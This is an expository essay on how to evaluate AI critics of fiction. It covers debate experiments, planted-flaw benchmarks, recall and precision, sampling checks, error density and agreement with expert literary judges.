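The comparison with consultancy also needs caution. Kenton and colleagues say consultancy is probably a weak baseline, because the adviser argues for the wrong answer half the time. An ordinary critic would presumably be right more often. But a critique is more like consultancy than debate, because it presents one view and nobody answers it. In Michael and colleagues' experiment, human advisers who argued for the wrong answer misled the judge 40% of the time.

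These results suggest that an opposing critic could be a valuable safeguard for someone judging a novel they have not read. They offer much less support for giving arguments to someone who has finished the book. The judges in the early experiments gained nothing from arguments even though they had only minutes with a story, and someone who has finished the book knows the text far better than they did.

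### Quotations helped more than arguments

The one benefit in the single-turn experiment came from quotations. Adding them to the 90 seconds of reading raised accuracy by about four to ten percentage points, depending on the group of questions, but adding arguments as well brought no further gain. Khan and colleagues found a similar pattern with AI judges, which did best with quotations alone, less well with quotations and arguments, and worst with arguments alone, because free text made it easier to defend the wrong answer.

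Research on fact-checking supports the same approach. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked people to check factual sentences written by an AI model, on cases where an AI fact-checker was unsure. Showing search results and selected quotations helped without making people rely too much on the AI, but adding the AI's explanation, verdict and confidence led to overreliance. The advantage of showing evidence alone disappeared as the checkers gained practice, so it may not last for someone who judges many books.

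It makes sense for a critique to show the quotations first and the inference afterwards, so that readers can consider the passages before learning the critic's conclusion.

The number of quotations can also mislead judges. In the single-turn experiment, each additional quotation raised the share of judges choosing an answer by 2.8 percentage points without arguments and 4.2 points with them. Some of this increase may be justified, since a good answer may have more passages that support it. But in a survey by Khan and colleagues, 81% of the sixteen judges who responded said they relied mostly on quotations. A critic could therefore be very convincing if it quoted five well-chosen passages and left out one that weakened its case.

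### Newer experiments

As measures of what AI can do, these experiments are now mostly of historical interest. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues gave hard QuALITY questions to people recruited online in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026). The majority answer was right 61.1% of the time, compared with 80.6% for GPT-5-mini, a small model.

Xu and colleagues then tried to help people with the questions the model was least confident about, which came from several subjects. Showing people the model's two likeliest answers, with explanations, raised their accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%. Most of the gain came from people adopting correct suggestions, and accuracy did not improve significantly where the AI was wrong. For stories, it worked better to break a question into smaller ones and ask people about the parts where the model was unsure. This raised accuracy on QuALITY by 25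 points, though only on a small set of questions. For a novel, this would mean asking the reader whether Tom still has one hand in chapter 31 before asking whether the plot is consistent.

Other recent experiments use factual claims instead of stories. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) had people judge claims about COVID-19 from AI models' arguments, without seeing the sources. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments, with 507 people in total, on little-known developments in science and technology. Judges chose between a true and a false statement before and after reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Accuracy did not improve when judges had a single adviser instead. The low starting point was partly deliberate,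 since about half the judges began with a mistaken belief about the topic, but their final accuracy was still only slightly above the 50% expected from guessing.

All of these experiments depended on questions with right answers. Khan and colleagues kept only questions that every reader with unlimited time had answered correctly and considered unambiguous. This selection removes the disagreements that make novels difficult to judge. The filter could admit "Does Tom have one hand or two?" but not "Is the ending too sentimental?", which a skilled advocate could answer either way with genuine quotations. The experiments therefore provide evidence about checkable flaws but leave open whether a well-supported critique improves judgments of taste.

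### Checking a random sample

If each remark takes ten minutes to check, checking all of six critiques with ten remarks each takes ten hours. Checking a random sample is much less work and gives a rough idea of how reliable the critic is.

Suppose that 12 of the 60 remarks are unsound and the reader checks ten, chosen at random. The first is sound with a probability of 48/60. If it is, 47 of the remaining 59 are sound, and so on. The chance that all ten are sound, and the check finds nothing wrong, is

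(48/60) × (47/59) × … × (39/51) ≈ 0.087, or about 8.7%.

Finding no unsound remarks in a check is therefore encouraging but not conclusive. If 14 remarks were unsound, nearly a quarter of the total, a check of ten would still miss all of them about 5% of the time. Larger samples reduce this risk quickly. With 12 unsound remarks, the chance of missing them all falls to about 2.1% for a sample of fifteen and 0.4% for a sample of twenty.

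These figures hold only if the reader recognises every unsound remark in the sample, which is optimistic because even a reader who checks the surrounding pages carefully can miss selective quotation. If the reader recognises each unsound remark only half the time, the chance of finding none in a sample of ten rises from 8.7% to about 34%.

Sampling is also a poor way to catch a single serious mistake. If only one of the 60 remarks is false, a sample of ten has a one-in-six chance of including it. The reader should therefore check every remark that could change the verdict on a book and sample from the rest.

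Once the critic has finished writing, its remarks should be numbered and a random number generator should choose which ones the reader checks. If the critic chose and had 48 sound remarks available, it could offer ten of those every time, and the check would never find a problem. This could happen without any deception, because a critic asked for typical examples may pick the remarks with the clearest quotations. Readers also tend to favor remarks with one quotation, which are quicker to check than contradictions between distant chapters, where mistakes are more likely. A reader who particularly distrusts the reported contradictions can draw a separate sample from those.

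Before starting, the reader should also decide what counts as unsound. A workable rule is to count a remark as unsound if a quotation doesn't match the text, if the context changes the quotation's meaning, if the quotation doesn't support the claim, or if the critic has left out a passage that refutes the claim. Finding two such remarks in a sample of ten suggests about 12 in the whole set, but the true number could easily be half or twice that. On matters of taste, the reader can check that the quotations are genuine and fairly chosen, but must still decide whether to agree.

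## Measuring how many real flaws the critic finds

Checking a random sample of a critic's remarks shows roughly how many are sound, but it doesn't reveal the flaws the critic missed. A critic that makes three correct remarks about a novel passes the check even if the book contains fifty contradictions. To measure what a critic misses, testers need a text with known flaws, and they usually get one by planting flaws in it.

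### Planting flaws and scoring the critic

Suppose a tester wants to plant a flaw involving Tom's hand. The tester takes a novel in which Tom stays one-handed to the end and rewrites a sentence in chapter 31 so that he ties a rope with both hands. A second person then checks that this is a contradiction, since a smith may have made Tom an iron hand in chapter 12. The tester records both passages and gives the critic the altered novel without mentioning the change.

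The critic gets credit only for a remark that identifies this contradiction. A general complaint about continuity doesn't count. Two measures summarise the result:

- Recall is the share of the planted flaws that the critic finds. If the tester plants 40 flaws across four novels and the critic finds 26, its recall is 26/40, or 65%.
- Precision is the share of the critic's remarks that are sound.

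With only 40 flaws, luck has a large effect on measured recall. A critic that finds 26 of them could plausibly have a true recall anywhere from 50% to 78%, so another critic that finds 30 is not clearly better.

Precision takes more work to measure, because the novels already contained flaws that their authors and editors had missed. A person therefore has to check every remark that doesn't match a planted flaw against the text. Suppose the critic makes 50 remarks, of which 26 match planted flaws. If 15 of the other 24 prove correct, the precision is 41/50, or 82%. Counting all 24 as false would give 52%.

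Planting works only for checkable flaws, so neither measure covers remarks on matters of taste.

### Planted contradictions in short stories

*Finding Flawed Fictions* (Ahuja, Sclar and Tsvetkov, 2025) describes the most careful published method for planting flaws in fiction. The planted flaws are continuity errors, which the paper defines as statements that must be false given the rest of the story and what readers know about the world. A famous natural example is Dr Watson's war wound, which is in different places in different Sherlock Holmes stories.

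Their procedure has six steps.

1. A language model divides a story into three acts and lists the facts that the first act establishes.
2. The model rates how much each fact matters to the later plot. Only facts of middling importance stay on the list, because contradicting a trivial fact changes nothing and contradicting a central one makes the story nonsensical.
3. The model rewrites the whole story as if one of these facts were false.
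4. A program joins the original first act to the rewritten second and third acts.
5. The program discards stories with no changes or too many. A model then judges five times whether the altered lines contradict the first act, and at least four of the five answers must be yes.
6. At least three people read each remaining story, and a majority must agree that the error is real.

A model had already approved all the stories that reached the last step, but people accepted only about 70% of them. Without the human check, a critic would have lost points for rightly ignoring the other 30%.

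The resulting test, FlawedFictions, has 207 flawed stories and 207 unaltered ones, with an average length of 731 words. A second set contains 200 fairy tales of 1,200 to 4,000 words, about half of them flawed. The detection task is to decide whether a story contains a continuity error. The localization task also requires identifying the erroneous sentence and the earlier one it contradicts. For an unaltered story the correct answer in both tasks is "no error", so a program that always gives that answer scores about 0.5.

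| | Detection, short stories | Localization, short stories | Detection, longer stories | Localization, longer stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "no error" | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.35 |
| o1 (medium effort) | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| GPT-4o, reasoning step by step | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.53 | 0.16 |
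| Human readers | 0.76 | 0.68 | not given | not given |

On the short stories, Claude 3.5 Sonnet did about as well as the human readers, who were nine undergraduates studying English. On the longer ones, the best localization score of any model was 0.53, hardly better than always answering "no error". Even these longer stories are less than a twentieth the length of a 90,000-word novel.

Longer reasoning mostly didn't help the models. OpenAI's o3-mini, at its highest reasoning effort, scored 0.07 for localization on the longer stories. Since a correct "no error" earns full credit, a score that low means it reported errors in at least 85% of the unaltered stories. A critic that raises so many false alarms could have high recall and still be useless to a reader.

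The false alarms followed a few patterns. Models treated a character's bluff as a contradiction, lost count of who was still alive, and flagged magic in fairy tales as an error. In one story, a character says he will try no suit more than once and then tries several suits, once each. Claude 3.5 Sonnet reported this as a contradiction. Human readers rarely misread a story in this way. Their mistakes were mostly overlooked details, so they had higher precision but lower recall than the best models.

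All these models date from early 2025 or before, and current ones may do much better. The scoring also treats every unaltered story as flawless, which penalises a model for finding a real plot hole in an old tale. When Ahuja and colleagues ran their best detector on original tales, it reported errors in 14% of one set and 31% of another. These percentages alone don't show how many of the reports were false alarms.

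### Finding the main problem

Recall counts a misspelt name the same as an ending that makes no sense, so a critic can find most of a book's flaws and still miss the one that should decide the verdict.

Rashkin, Clark and colleagues (2025), in *Help Me Write a Story*, tested for this with a dataset called StoryFeedback. They took 326 very short stories and automatically damaged each one in three ways. In one story, a family on holiday in Italy asks a stranger to take their photograph. The stranger agrees ("They obliged"), and the photograph becomes the family's favourite.

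- Translating the story into German and back ten times turned "They obliged" into "You hesitated".
- Swapping two neighbouring sentences made the picture a favourite before the stranger had agreed to take it.
- Deleting a sentence removed the request to the stranger, so that "They obliged" no longer referred to anyone.

Eight models then gave feedback on the damaged and original stories, with instructions to call a text perfect if they saw no problems. A quarter of the stories were undamaged, so a model that called stories perfect at random would be right 25% of the time. When Gemini 1.5 Pro, the best of the eight, called a story perfect, it was right 52% of the time, so almost half of those stories were damaged. GPT-4 was right 40% of the time, and Bloomz 7B, the smallest model, 24%.

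People also rated 1,920 pieces of feedback, with three raters for each. They found that most of the feedback was specific to the story and that most of the suggestions would have improved it. But the models often missed the biggest problem and commented on a smaller one, and they tended to offer praise when a story had serious problems.

The raters often disagreed about what the biggest problem was. Rashkin and colleagues measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Alpha was 0.33 on whether the feedback had found the biggest problem, and only 0.15 on whether a story that a model had called perfect really was perfect. Random damage may be part of the reason, because few readers would have noticed if the program had deleted "They obliged" from the holiday story.

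The stories are only a few sentences long and the models date from 2024 or earlier, so the scores are weak evidence of how a current critic would handle a novel. The distinction between finding flaws and finding the main one still applies. A tester can measure it by having several people grade the planted flaws for severity before the critic sees the book. Suppose they agree that 8 of the 40 are serious, and the critic's 26 finds include only 3 of those. Its recall is then 65% overall but 38% for the serious flaws. It also helps to record where the serious flaws appear in the critique, since a reader short of time may read only the first few remarks.

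### Errors per 10,000 words

Testers can measure how good a critic is by planting flaws for it to find. Once they know that, they can use the critic to help measure how flawed a text is. *Lost in Stories* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) did this with ConStory-Bench, a set of 2,000 requests for stories of 8,000 to 10,000 words. Various models wrote the stories, and an automated checker looked for contradictions. A checker does only part of a critic's job, because it lists only errors.

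The checker looks for nineteen types of error in five categories.

| Category | Types of error |
|---|---|
| Timeline and plot | conflicting dates; conflicting durations; one person in two places at once; effects without a cause; causes with the wrong effect; abandoned plot elements |
| Characterization | contradictory memories; knowledge a character couldn't have; fluctuating skills; forgotten abilities |
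| World and setting | broken rules of the story's world; broken social norms without consequences; shifting geography |
| Facts and details | changes in appearance; confused names; inconsistent numbers |
| Narration and style | confused point of view; unsuitable tone; unexplained changes of style |

For each category, a model (OpenAI's o4-mini) extracts passages that may conflict and compares them in pairs. When it finds a contradiction, it records both quotations, their positions and an explanation. A reader can verify some of these in seconds, such as a report that quotes a sentence about Dorian's blue eyes and a later one in which he and his twin have "matching emerald eyes".

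Readers can also use the recorded quotations to catch the checker's mistakes. Li and colleagues present five reports as representative examples, and at least two look doubtful. In one, the narrator has been hitchhiking since the age of twenty-one, "a full decade before the millennium turned", and later says he has been doing it for about six years. The checker took the first statement to mean that he had hitchhiked for ten years, but it says when he began, so there is no contradiction if the story takes place around 1996. In the other, the narrator lives beneath the ruins of a forgotten opera house and then describes a night when the house was "alive with anticipation", which could easily be a memory. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish errors from contradictions that an author intended, such as those that set up a surprise ending.

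Longer stories have more room for errors, so Li and colleagues report error density, the number of errors per 10,000 words. Two errors in 8,000 words give a density of 2.5. GPT-5 had the lowest average density, 0.113, or about one reported error per eleven stories. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 0.305, Claude Sonnet 4.5 0.520, and DeepSeek-R1 3.419.

These figures depend on how many errors the checker misses. To measure this, Li and colleagues had a model write 200 stories with 1,000 planted errors in total. The checker found 550 of them, a recall of 55%. Recall was 62.5% for facts and details but only 35% for narration and style. The checker made 622 reports, so its precision was 88% if every report that did not match a planted error is counted as false. The true precision may be higher, because the model that wrote the stories could also have made unintended mistakes.

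Recall and precision make it possible to correct a density:

corrected density = reported density × precision / recall.

For GPT-5 this gives 0.113 × 0.884 / 0.55, or about 0.18. The correction assumes that the errors models make by accident are as easy to find as the ones planted for the test.

Two professional web-novel writers looked for the same planted errors and found far fewer than the checker did. Li and colleagues report their recall as 17.1% in one place and 13.9% in another. But the writers were paid a dollar per story and finished all 200 in two days, which is less than five minutes per story if they worked eight-hour days. The checker therefore beat hurried readers, and careful readers might find many more of the errors.

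Small samples are another problem because errors are rare. *ConWriter* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that its writing system cut GPT-5's error density on short stories by 78%, from 0.314 to 0.068. Each figure is an average over only twenty stories. At the lengths involved, the difference is roughly two reported errors compared with one.

### Why longer books seem to have fewer errors

Dividing by length makes stories comparable only if the checker is equally thorough at every length. Wan and Chen (2026), in *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking*, found that the checker was not equally thorough. They had a model judge complete stories that an AI system had written from 20 prompts. The model reported an average of 3.7 contradictions in stories of about 20,000 words, 6.8 at 50,000 and 9.3 at 100,000. If errors had grown in proportion to length, the longest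 stories would have had about 18.

The density therefore fell by half, from 1.78 to 0.91 errors per 10,000 words. The stories probably did not become twice as consistent as they grew, since a writer has more details to remember in a longer story. Wan and Chen attribute the fall to the checker, which cannot list every contradiction in such a long text. In a comparison of two novels of different lengths, the same bias would make the longer one look more consistent than it is.

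They fix this by keeping the examined stretch of text the same size. They insert a marker about 10,000 words before the end of the story. The checker still reads the whole story, but it reports a contradiction only if the later of the two conflicting passages comes after the marker. They then divide the number of errors by the length of the text after the marker.

In a 90,000-word novel with forty equal chapters, the last four chapters would be a 9,000-word window. If the detective reads a burned letter in chapter 38 and nothing explains how it survived, that counts as an error, even though the fire was in chapter 6. Tom's rope in chapter 31 doesn't count, because it comes before the window.

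When the checker read stories in windows, the error density no longer fell steadily as stories got longer. For the final version of Wan and Chen's writing system, using the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash, it was 8.4 errors per 10,000 words at 20,000 words, 8.9 at 50,000 and 7.2 at 100,000. These figures are several times higher than those from whole-story checks. The comparison is rough because the windowed figures come from a later version of the system, but it suggests that a checker given an entire book leaves out most of the errors it would report in a short stretch.

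A window doesn't shorten the text that the checker has to remember. To test the checker's memory, Wan and Chen inserted 120 pairs of contradictory statements into stories, with the two statements up to about 101,000 words apart. The checker, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, reported 119 of the pairs in the right category. An earlier, weaker checker found 93% in stories of 10,000 to 20,000 words but only 53% in stories of 50,000 to 100,000 words.

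This near-perfect result applies to inserted contradictions that were explicit and conspicuous, whereas a real continuity error may depend on a half-sentence about who was in the room. Wan and Chen also inserted 24 harmless pairs as controls, and the checker wrongly reported a quarter of them as the kind of contradiction being tested. It reported 79% of the controls as some kind of error, most often a change of style, because the inserted sentences didn't sound like the rest of the story. A tester should therefore write planted flaws in the author's own style and include harmless edits as well. Otherwise a critic could score well just by noticing where the text was edited.

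The checker also filed each inserted contradiction under about four types on average, so a raw count of reports can make one mistake look like four. Evaluators should merge reports of the same flaw before calculating a density.

Error densities from different checkers are not comparable. Wan and Chen's checker, which counted each type of error once per story, found 5.4 errors per 10,000 words in stories of about that length that GPT-5.6 Luna wrote in a single attempt. Li and colleagues' checker had found 0.113 for GPT-5. The newer model is unlikely to make nearly fifty times as many errors as the older one, so most of the difference probably comes from the checkers and their instructions.

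The position of the window also matters. In Li and colleagues' stories, contradictions were most common around the middle, so a window at the end may not be typical of the book. To critique a whole novel, the window can move through the text four chapters at a time, in ten passes. Each pass also has to cover all the earlier chapters, so the critic processes about five and a half times the length of the novel. That is a reasonable amount of processing for a critique meant to be thorough, though the method has yet to be tested on natural flaws in full-length books.

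### Estimating the flaws nobody has found

Planted flaws allow a rough estimate of how many natural ones a book contains. In the earlier example, the critic found 65% of the planted flaws and 15 natural ones. If it finds both kinds at the same rate, the four novels contain about 23 natural flaws (15/0.65). The true number is higher if natural flaws are harder to find than planted ones.

Another method needs no planted flaws. Two critics examine the same novel separately, and a person confirms every remark. Suppose the first critic finds 30 genuine flaws and the second finds 24, with 12 flaws on both lists. The second critic has found 12 of the first one's 30, or 40%. If it finds 40% of all the flaws in the book, its 24 must be 40% of the total, which makes the total 60. In general,

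estimated total = (flaws found by A × flaws found by B) / flaws found by both,

and here 30 × 24 / 12 = 60. The critics have found 42 different flaws between them, so the estimate implies that another 18 remain. Ecologists count fish in a lake in much the same way, by marking one catch and seeing how many marked fish turn up in the next.

The estimate is imprecise because the overlap depends partly on chance. An overlap of 10 or 14 would not have been surprising, and would have given a total of 72 or 51.

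A person has to check that the flaws are real before estimating the total. Two critics rarely invent the same flaw, so invented flaws lengthen both lists without adding to the overlap, which makes the estimate too high. If 5 of the first critic's 30 remarks and 4 of the second's 24 were false, and all 12 shared ones were sound, the estimate would fall from 30 × 24 / 12, or 60, to 25 × 20 / 12, or about 42.

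The method also assumes that the critics' successes are independent, meaning that the second critic is no more likely to find a flaw the first found than one the first missed. This is rarely true. Suppose the novel has 100 flaws, and 40 of them are contradictions between distant chapters that neither critic can detect. Of the remaining 60, the first critic finds 30 and the second finds 24, with 12 in common, the overlap expected by chance. The formula gives 60 again, missing the 40 flaws that neither critic can detect.

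The same bias appears in a milder form when some flaws are easier to notice than others, because both critics find the obvious ones and their lists overlap more. With 18 shared flaws instead of 12, the estimate drops to 40, even if the book has 60. Strong models from different companies tend to make many of the same errors, so an estimate from two AI critics is best read as a minimum. But if one critic concentrates on the plot and the other on the prose, their lists will barely overlap, and the estimate will be too high.

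A tester can use planted flaws to check whether two critics tend to miss the same ones. Suppose the first critic misses 14 of the 40 planted flaws and the second misses 18. If their misses were independent, they would have about 14 × 18 / 40, or 6, in common. If they have 12 in common, the two-critic estimate for that book is probably much too low. Pairing an AI critic with a careful human reader should reduce this overlap, because the undergraduates in the FlawedFictions test made different kinds of mistakes from the models. But both can easily miss a contradiction between distant chapters, such as 4 and 31, so the tester should plant some flaws that far apart and report the recall for them separately.

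## Comparing the critic with expert literary judgment

On matters of taste, where planted flaws are no help, researchers usually compare the critic with experts, such as editors or trained writers. There are four things to compare:

- the verdict, such as giving the mystery with the burned letter 5 out of 10
- the ranking, such as placing the mystery below a certain war novel
- the faults named, such as a problem in chapter 38
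- the reasons, such as the view that one line in chapter 22 is too little preparation for the twist.

A critic can match an editor's rankings, scores or reasons without matching the others. Suppose an editor scores three novels 4, 5 and 7. A critic that scores them 7, 8 and 10 gives the same ranking, but each score is three points higher. A critic that scores them 5, 4 and 7 comes much closer to the editor's scores but reverses the order of the first two novels. The editor and the critic may also object to chapter 38 for unrelated reasons that lead to different revisions. The author might add a scene if the editor thinks the twist comes from nowhere, or cut a speech if the critic objects that the detective talks too long.

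Simple agreement on verdicts can also look better than it is. If an editor rejects 90 of 100 manuscripts, a critic that rejects everything unread agrees with the editor 90% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Chance agreement is also 90% in this example, so kappa is 0.

### Ranking writers is easier than judging one story

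*Do Language Models Enjoy Their Own Stories?* (Chhun, Suchanek and Clavel, 2024) shows that two of these comparisons can give very different results. It used 1,056 short stories, most written by language models that are now very old. Three people had rated each story from 1 to 5 on six criteria: relevance to the prompt, coherence, empathy, surprise, engagement and complexity. Several newer models then rated the same stories.

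When Chhun and colleagues averaged each writing system's scores across its stories, the best judge (Beluga-13B, a small open model) ranked the systems much as people did. Its Kendall correlation with the human ratings was 0.70, compared with 0.73 for an individual human rater. On individual stories, its correlation was only 0.25. Ignoring ties, these correlations mean that it put about 85% of pairs of systems in the same order as people did, but only about 62% of pairs of stories.

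Averaging explains much of the gap, because a judge's random errors largely cancel out over many stories. They don't cancel out for someone choosing between just two novels. A developer could therefore reasonably use such a model to compare writing systems, but a reader should not rely on its judgment of one book.

The explanations were even weaker. Three people checked each of 100 explanations that Beluga-13B had given for its ratings. The grammar was nearly always fine, but 31% of the explanations made claims without pointing to anything in the story. In the same experiment, 40% of the ratings came with no explanation, although the instructions asked for one. Giving the models the human raters' detailed guidelines did not help, and tended to lower their agreement with people. Current models may explain their ratings much better, but good agreement with human scores would not show that they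 do.

### The ceiling set by expert disagreement

Experts disagree with one another, which limits how well any critic can match them. Suppose experts independently choose the better of two novels, and each has an 80% chance of choosing the one that most experts would prefer. An ideal critic always picks the majority's favourite in this example.

| Comparison | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Two experts with each other | 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% |
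| Ideal critic with one expert | 80% |
| Ideal critic with the majority of three experts | 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 ≈ 90% |

Even an ideal critic, which always picks the option most experts prefer, disagrees with a single expert one time in five. A figure such as "75% agreement with experts" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether the critic was compared with individual experts or with a panel's majority vote. If it was compared with individual experts, 75% is close to the ceiling of 80%, and means that the critic picks the option most experts prefer about 92% of the time. If it was compared with the majority vote of three experts, 75% means that it picks that option about 82% of the time. A fourth expert would agree with the panel's majority about 74% of the time, so the critic would be doing roughly as well as one more expert.

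The example assumes that experts share a preference and depart from it at random, but real experts may belong to camps. If half like spare prose and half like ornate prose, there is no majority favourite, and a critic that matches one camp will disagree with the other. It is therefore better to also report the critic's agreement with each expert separately.

### Models that agree with each other

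The best-known early comparison with experts, published by Tuhin Chakrabarty and colleagues in 2023, used the TTCW, the fourteen yes-or-no tests of a story's creativity. According to Chhun and colleagues' summary, stories by language models passed fewer of the tests than stories by people, and the models' evaluations did not correlate positively with the human ones. The models of 2023 were far weaker than current ones, so the result is mainly useful as a starting point.

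A year later, in *Evaluating Creative Short Story Generation in Humans and Large Language Models*, Ismayilzada, Stevenson and van der Plas (2024) compared three kinds of judge on the same texts. They asked 60 people and 60 models to write stories of at most five sentences around three given words, such as "stamp", "letter" and "send", while avoiding the obvious plot. After removing unusable entries, they had 431 stories.

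The experts were two graduate psychology students with creative writing experience. Claude, Gemini and GPT-4 also rated every story, and 96 people without special training rated 273 of them. Ismayilzada and colleagues used the intraclass correlation (ICC) to measure agreement within each group. The ICC is 1 when all raters give a story the same score. It ranged from 0.86 to 0.94 for the models' ratings of creativity, originality, surprise and effectiveness. Across all the questions, it ranged from 0.62 to 0.90 for the experts and from 0.43 to 0.71 for the untrained raters.

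The models gave the most consistent ratings, but they rated the AI-written stories as more creative than the human ones, as did the untrained raters. The experts' ratings generally followed a set of automated measures, on which the human stories were more novel, surprising and varied. The AI stories repeated the phrase "in the heart of the" 33 times. Further analysis suggested that the models and the untrained raters responded to complex language, including the number of words, while the experts responded to complexity of meaning.

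If three judges all scored stories by counting words, their intraclass correlation (ICC) would be a perfect 1, and a fourth judge using the same method would give the same scores, but none of them would have assessed creativity. Language models also tend to share errors, so high agreement among them shows only that their scores contain little random error. Averaging the scores would preserve any shared bias.

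This caution applies to experts too. Two students from one field may agree because they learned the same taste, and automated measures of novelty are a crude check on their judgments. The study's one question with a known correct answer was whether a person or an AI wrote each story. The experts were much more reliable on it than the untrained raters. The three models agreed closely about creativity but only moderately on this question, with an ICC of 0.43.

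### When experts and lay readers part ways

The most detailed recent comparison of expert and lay taste is Chakrabarty and Dhillon's *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026). They asked 28 writers, nearly all from leading American creative writing programs, to imitate one of 50 acclaimed authors in a passage of 200 to 450 words. Each writer received twenty sample excerpts and a description of the author's style and of what should happen in the passage. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same material in their prompts (in-context prompting). In a second condition, Chakrabarty and Dhillon further trained (fine-tuned) GPT-4o on the complete works of each of 30 living authors.

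The 28 writers also served as expert judges, but never judged their own work. Three experts and five lay judges compared each human passage with an AI passage on the same content, without knowing which was which. The lay judges came from a group of 131 college-educated people recruited online. The table shows the share of pairs in which the majority chose the human passage.

| | Experts | Lay judges |
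|---|---|---|
| Writing quality, in-context prompting | 82.7% | 44.0% |
| Writing quality, after fine-tuning | 37.8% | 31.1% |
| Closeness to the author's style, in-context prompting | 72.0% | 52.7% |
| Closeness to the author's style, after fine-tuning | 18.9% | 20.0% |

With prompting alone, experts strongly preferred the human writing and lay judges had no clear preference. The paper's abstract describes lay judges as consistently preferring AI, but a 44% result from 150 pairs could easily come from an even split. After fine-tuning, both groups preferred the AI passages.

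The reversal shows that a critic could match most of the experts' verdicts without exercising literary judgment. Suppose a critic had learned only to recognise typical AI prose and always voted for the other passage. If it recognised AI prose perfectly, it would agree with the experts' majority on 82.7% of the first set of pairs, but on only 37.8% of the pairs with fine-tuned passages. A tester who had looked at the critic's reasons would have noticed the problem from the first set alone.

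Lay judges and experts also gave different reasons. Lay judges mostly praised writing that flowed well, was well organised or was easy to follow. They mentioned emotional effects in general terms such as "moving" or "powerful". Experts wrote longer explanations, 126 words on average compared with 79, and more often cited particular lines. They discussed the narrator's perspective, the characters' inner lives, imagery, syntax and pacing, and they objected to repetition and overwriting.

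The same feature sometimes led to opposite verdicts. In one pair of passages about a character called Kant who spends his life online, an expert admired the second because its internet slang and odd narrative voice revealed his humour and self-deprecation. A lay judge found the same passage hard to grasp, had to reread it and preferred the plainer one. David Foster Wallace was famous for long sentences, and another lay judge complained about their length in an imitation of him.

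In other pairs, the judges reached the same verdict for different reasons. An expert and a lay judge both preferred the fine-tuned AI's imitation of Marilynne Robinson. The expert explained how a series of parallel clauses gave one sentence its rhythm, while the lay judge quoted a different sentence and called it a beautiful image. Experts sometimes agreed on reasons as well, as when two independently criticised an imitation of Annie Ernaux for explaining too much.

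### Which group a critic should match

If a publisher wants to know how many people will enjoy a thriller, the critic should predict the reactions of thriller readers, and an expert's complaint about overwriting may be irrelevant. NovelCritique, which was trained on Goodreads reviews, has roughly this purpose. Someone who wants help judging a book for themselves needs observations they could not easily make alone, and for this the critic is better modeled on experts. Experts name the feature that produced an effect and point to the lines, so a reader can check those lines and disagree, which they can't do with a comment like "it flows well".

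The lay judges also agreed with one another less than the experts did about writing quality, with a kappa of 0.07 to 0.22 compared with 0.41 to 0.67. If readers differ that much, no critic could reliably predict an individual lay reader's verdict from the text alone, though it could still predict the average of a large group.

Expert taste has limits, though. These experts were 25 to 35 years old, lived in the United States and came from a small set of writing programs. They might undervalue a well-made romance, and the AI was competing with their own work. They were also unsure of their standards. When one of them learned that she had preferred AI passages, she said she had been "looking primarily for just readability" and worried that she had chosen the easier passage over the more original one.

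A sensible compromise is to have the critic point out what experts would notice and let the reader judge how much it matters. For example, the critic might report that the sentences in chapter 5 average sixty words and explain what that length achieves, and the reader can decide whether it is enjoyable or tedious.

### Whether written reasons improve the verdict

Experts may be valuable for their reasons, but Fein, Russo and colleagues (2026) found in *LitBench* that writing out reasons before giving a verdict made the models they trained as judges less accurate. They collected pairs of stories from a Reddit forum where users respond to a shared prompt, and counted the story with clearly more upvotes as the better one. They trained on the 43,827 pairs that *StoryAlign* cites and tested on another 2,480. The stories average 550 words.

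| Judge | Agreement with upvotes |
|---|---|
| Best untrained model (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) | 73% |
| Model trained to give only a verdict | 78% |
| Model trained to give reasons, then a verdict | 72% |

Upvotes tend to favor longer stories and stories posted earlier, which have more time to collect them. Fein and colleagues therefore used only pairs in which the winner had appeared later than the loser, and balanced the pairs so that length could not predict the result. These steps remove two obvious biases, but the judges are still predicting the taste of a forum that likes twists and clever punchlines, so their agreement with upvotes does not directly measure their agreement with experts.

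The six-point loss is also narrower evidence than it seems, because GPT-4.1 wrote the reasons in the training data. The model learned to imitate another model's explanations of why one story had won, and nobody had asked the forum's users for theirs. Liu and colleagues' small models also did worse after learning to reason before reviewing, and that reasoning came from models too. The untrained judges all gave explanations before their verdicts, so we can't tell from the 73% whether reasons helped them. Larger versions of the trained judge lost less and reached 74% with reasons.

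A follow-up test with people helps interpret the 78% figure. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o wrote 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and a trained judge picked the best and worst of them. When 46 online workers compared the two, they chose the judge's favourite only 56.4% of the time. The judge had learned from differences between human stories, and what it learned apparently carried over only slightly to AI-written ones.

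### Learning from experts' reasoning

An alternative is to train on reasons from real experts. Zou and Xu (2026) tried this with about 100 examples in *Creative Quality Alignment*. An interviewer kept asking a fiction expert why, until the expert had spelled out the steps behind a judgment. The typical result has the form "at first I thought this worked, but given what the character knows, the other choice is better".

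Conversation replaced a more structured scheme that had failed. That scheme asked annotators to score each decision in a story on six main dimensions, most with several levels of subdivision. Annotators often felt that a paragraph did not work as a whole but could not attribute the failure to any single heading, and the scores they produced distorted their judgment. This is a reason to let a critic make some remarks about a whole passage rather than force every remark into a category such as plot or style.

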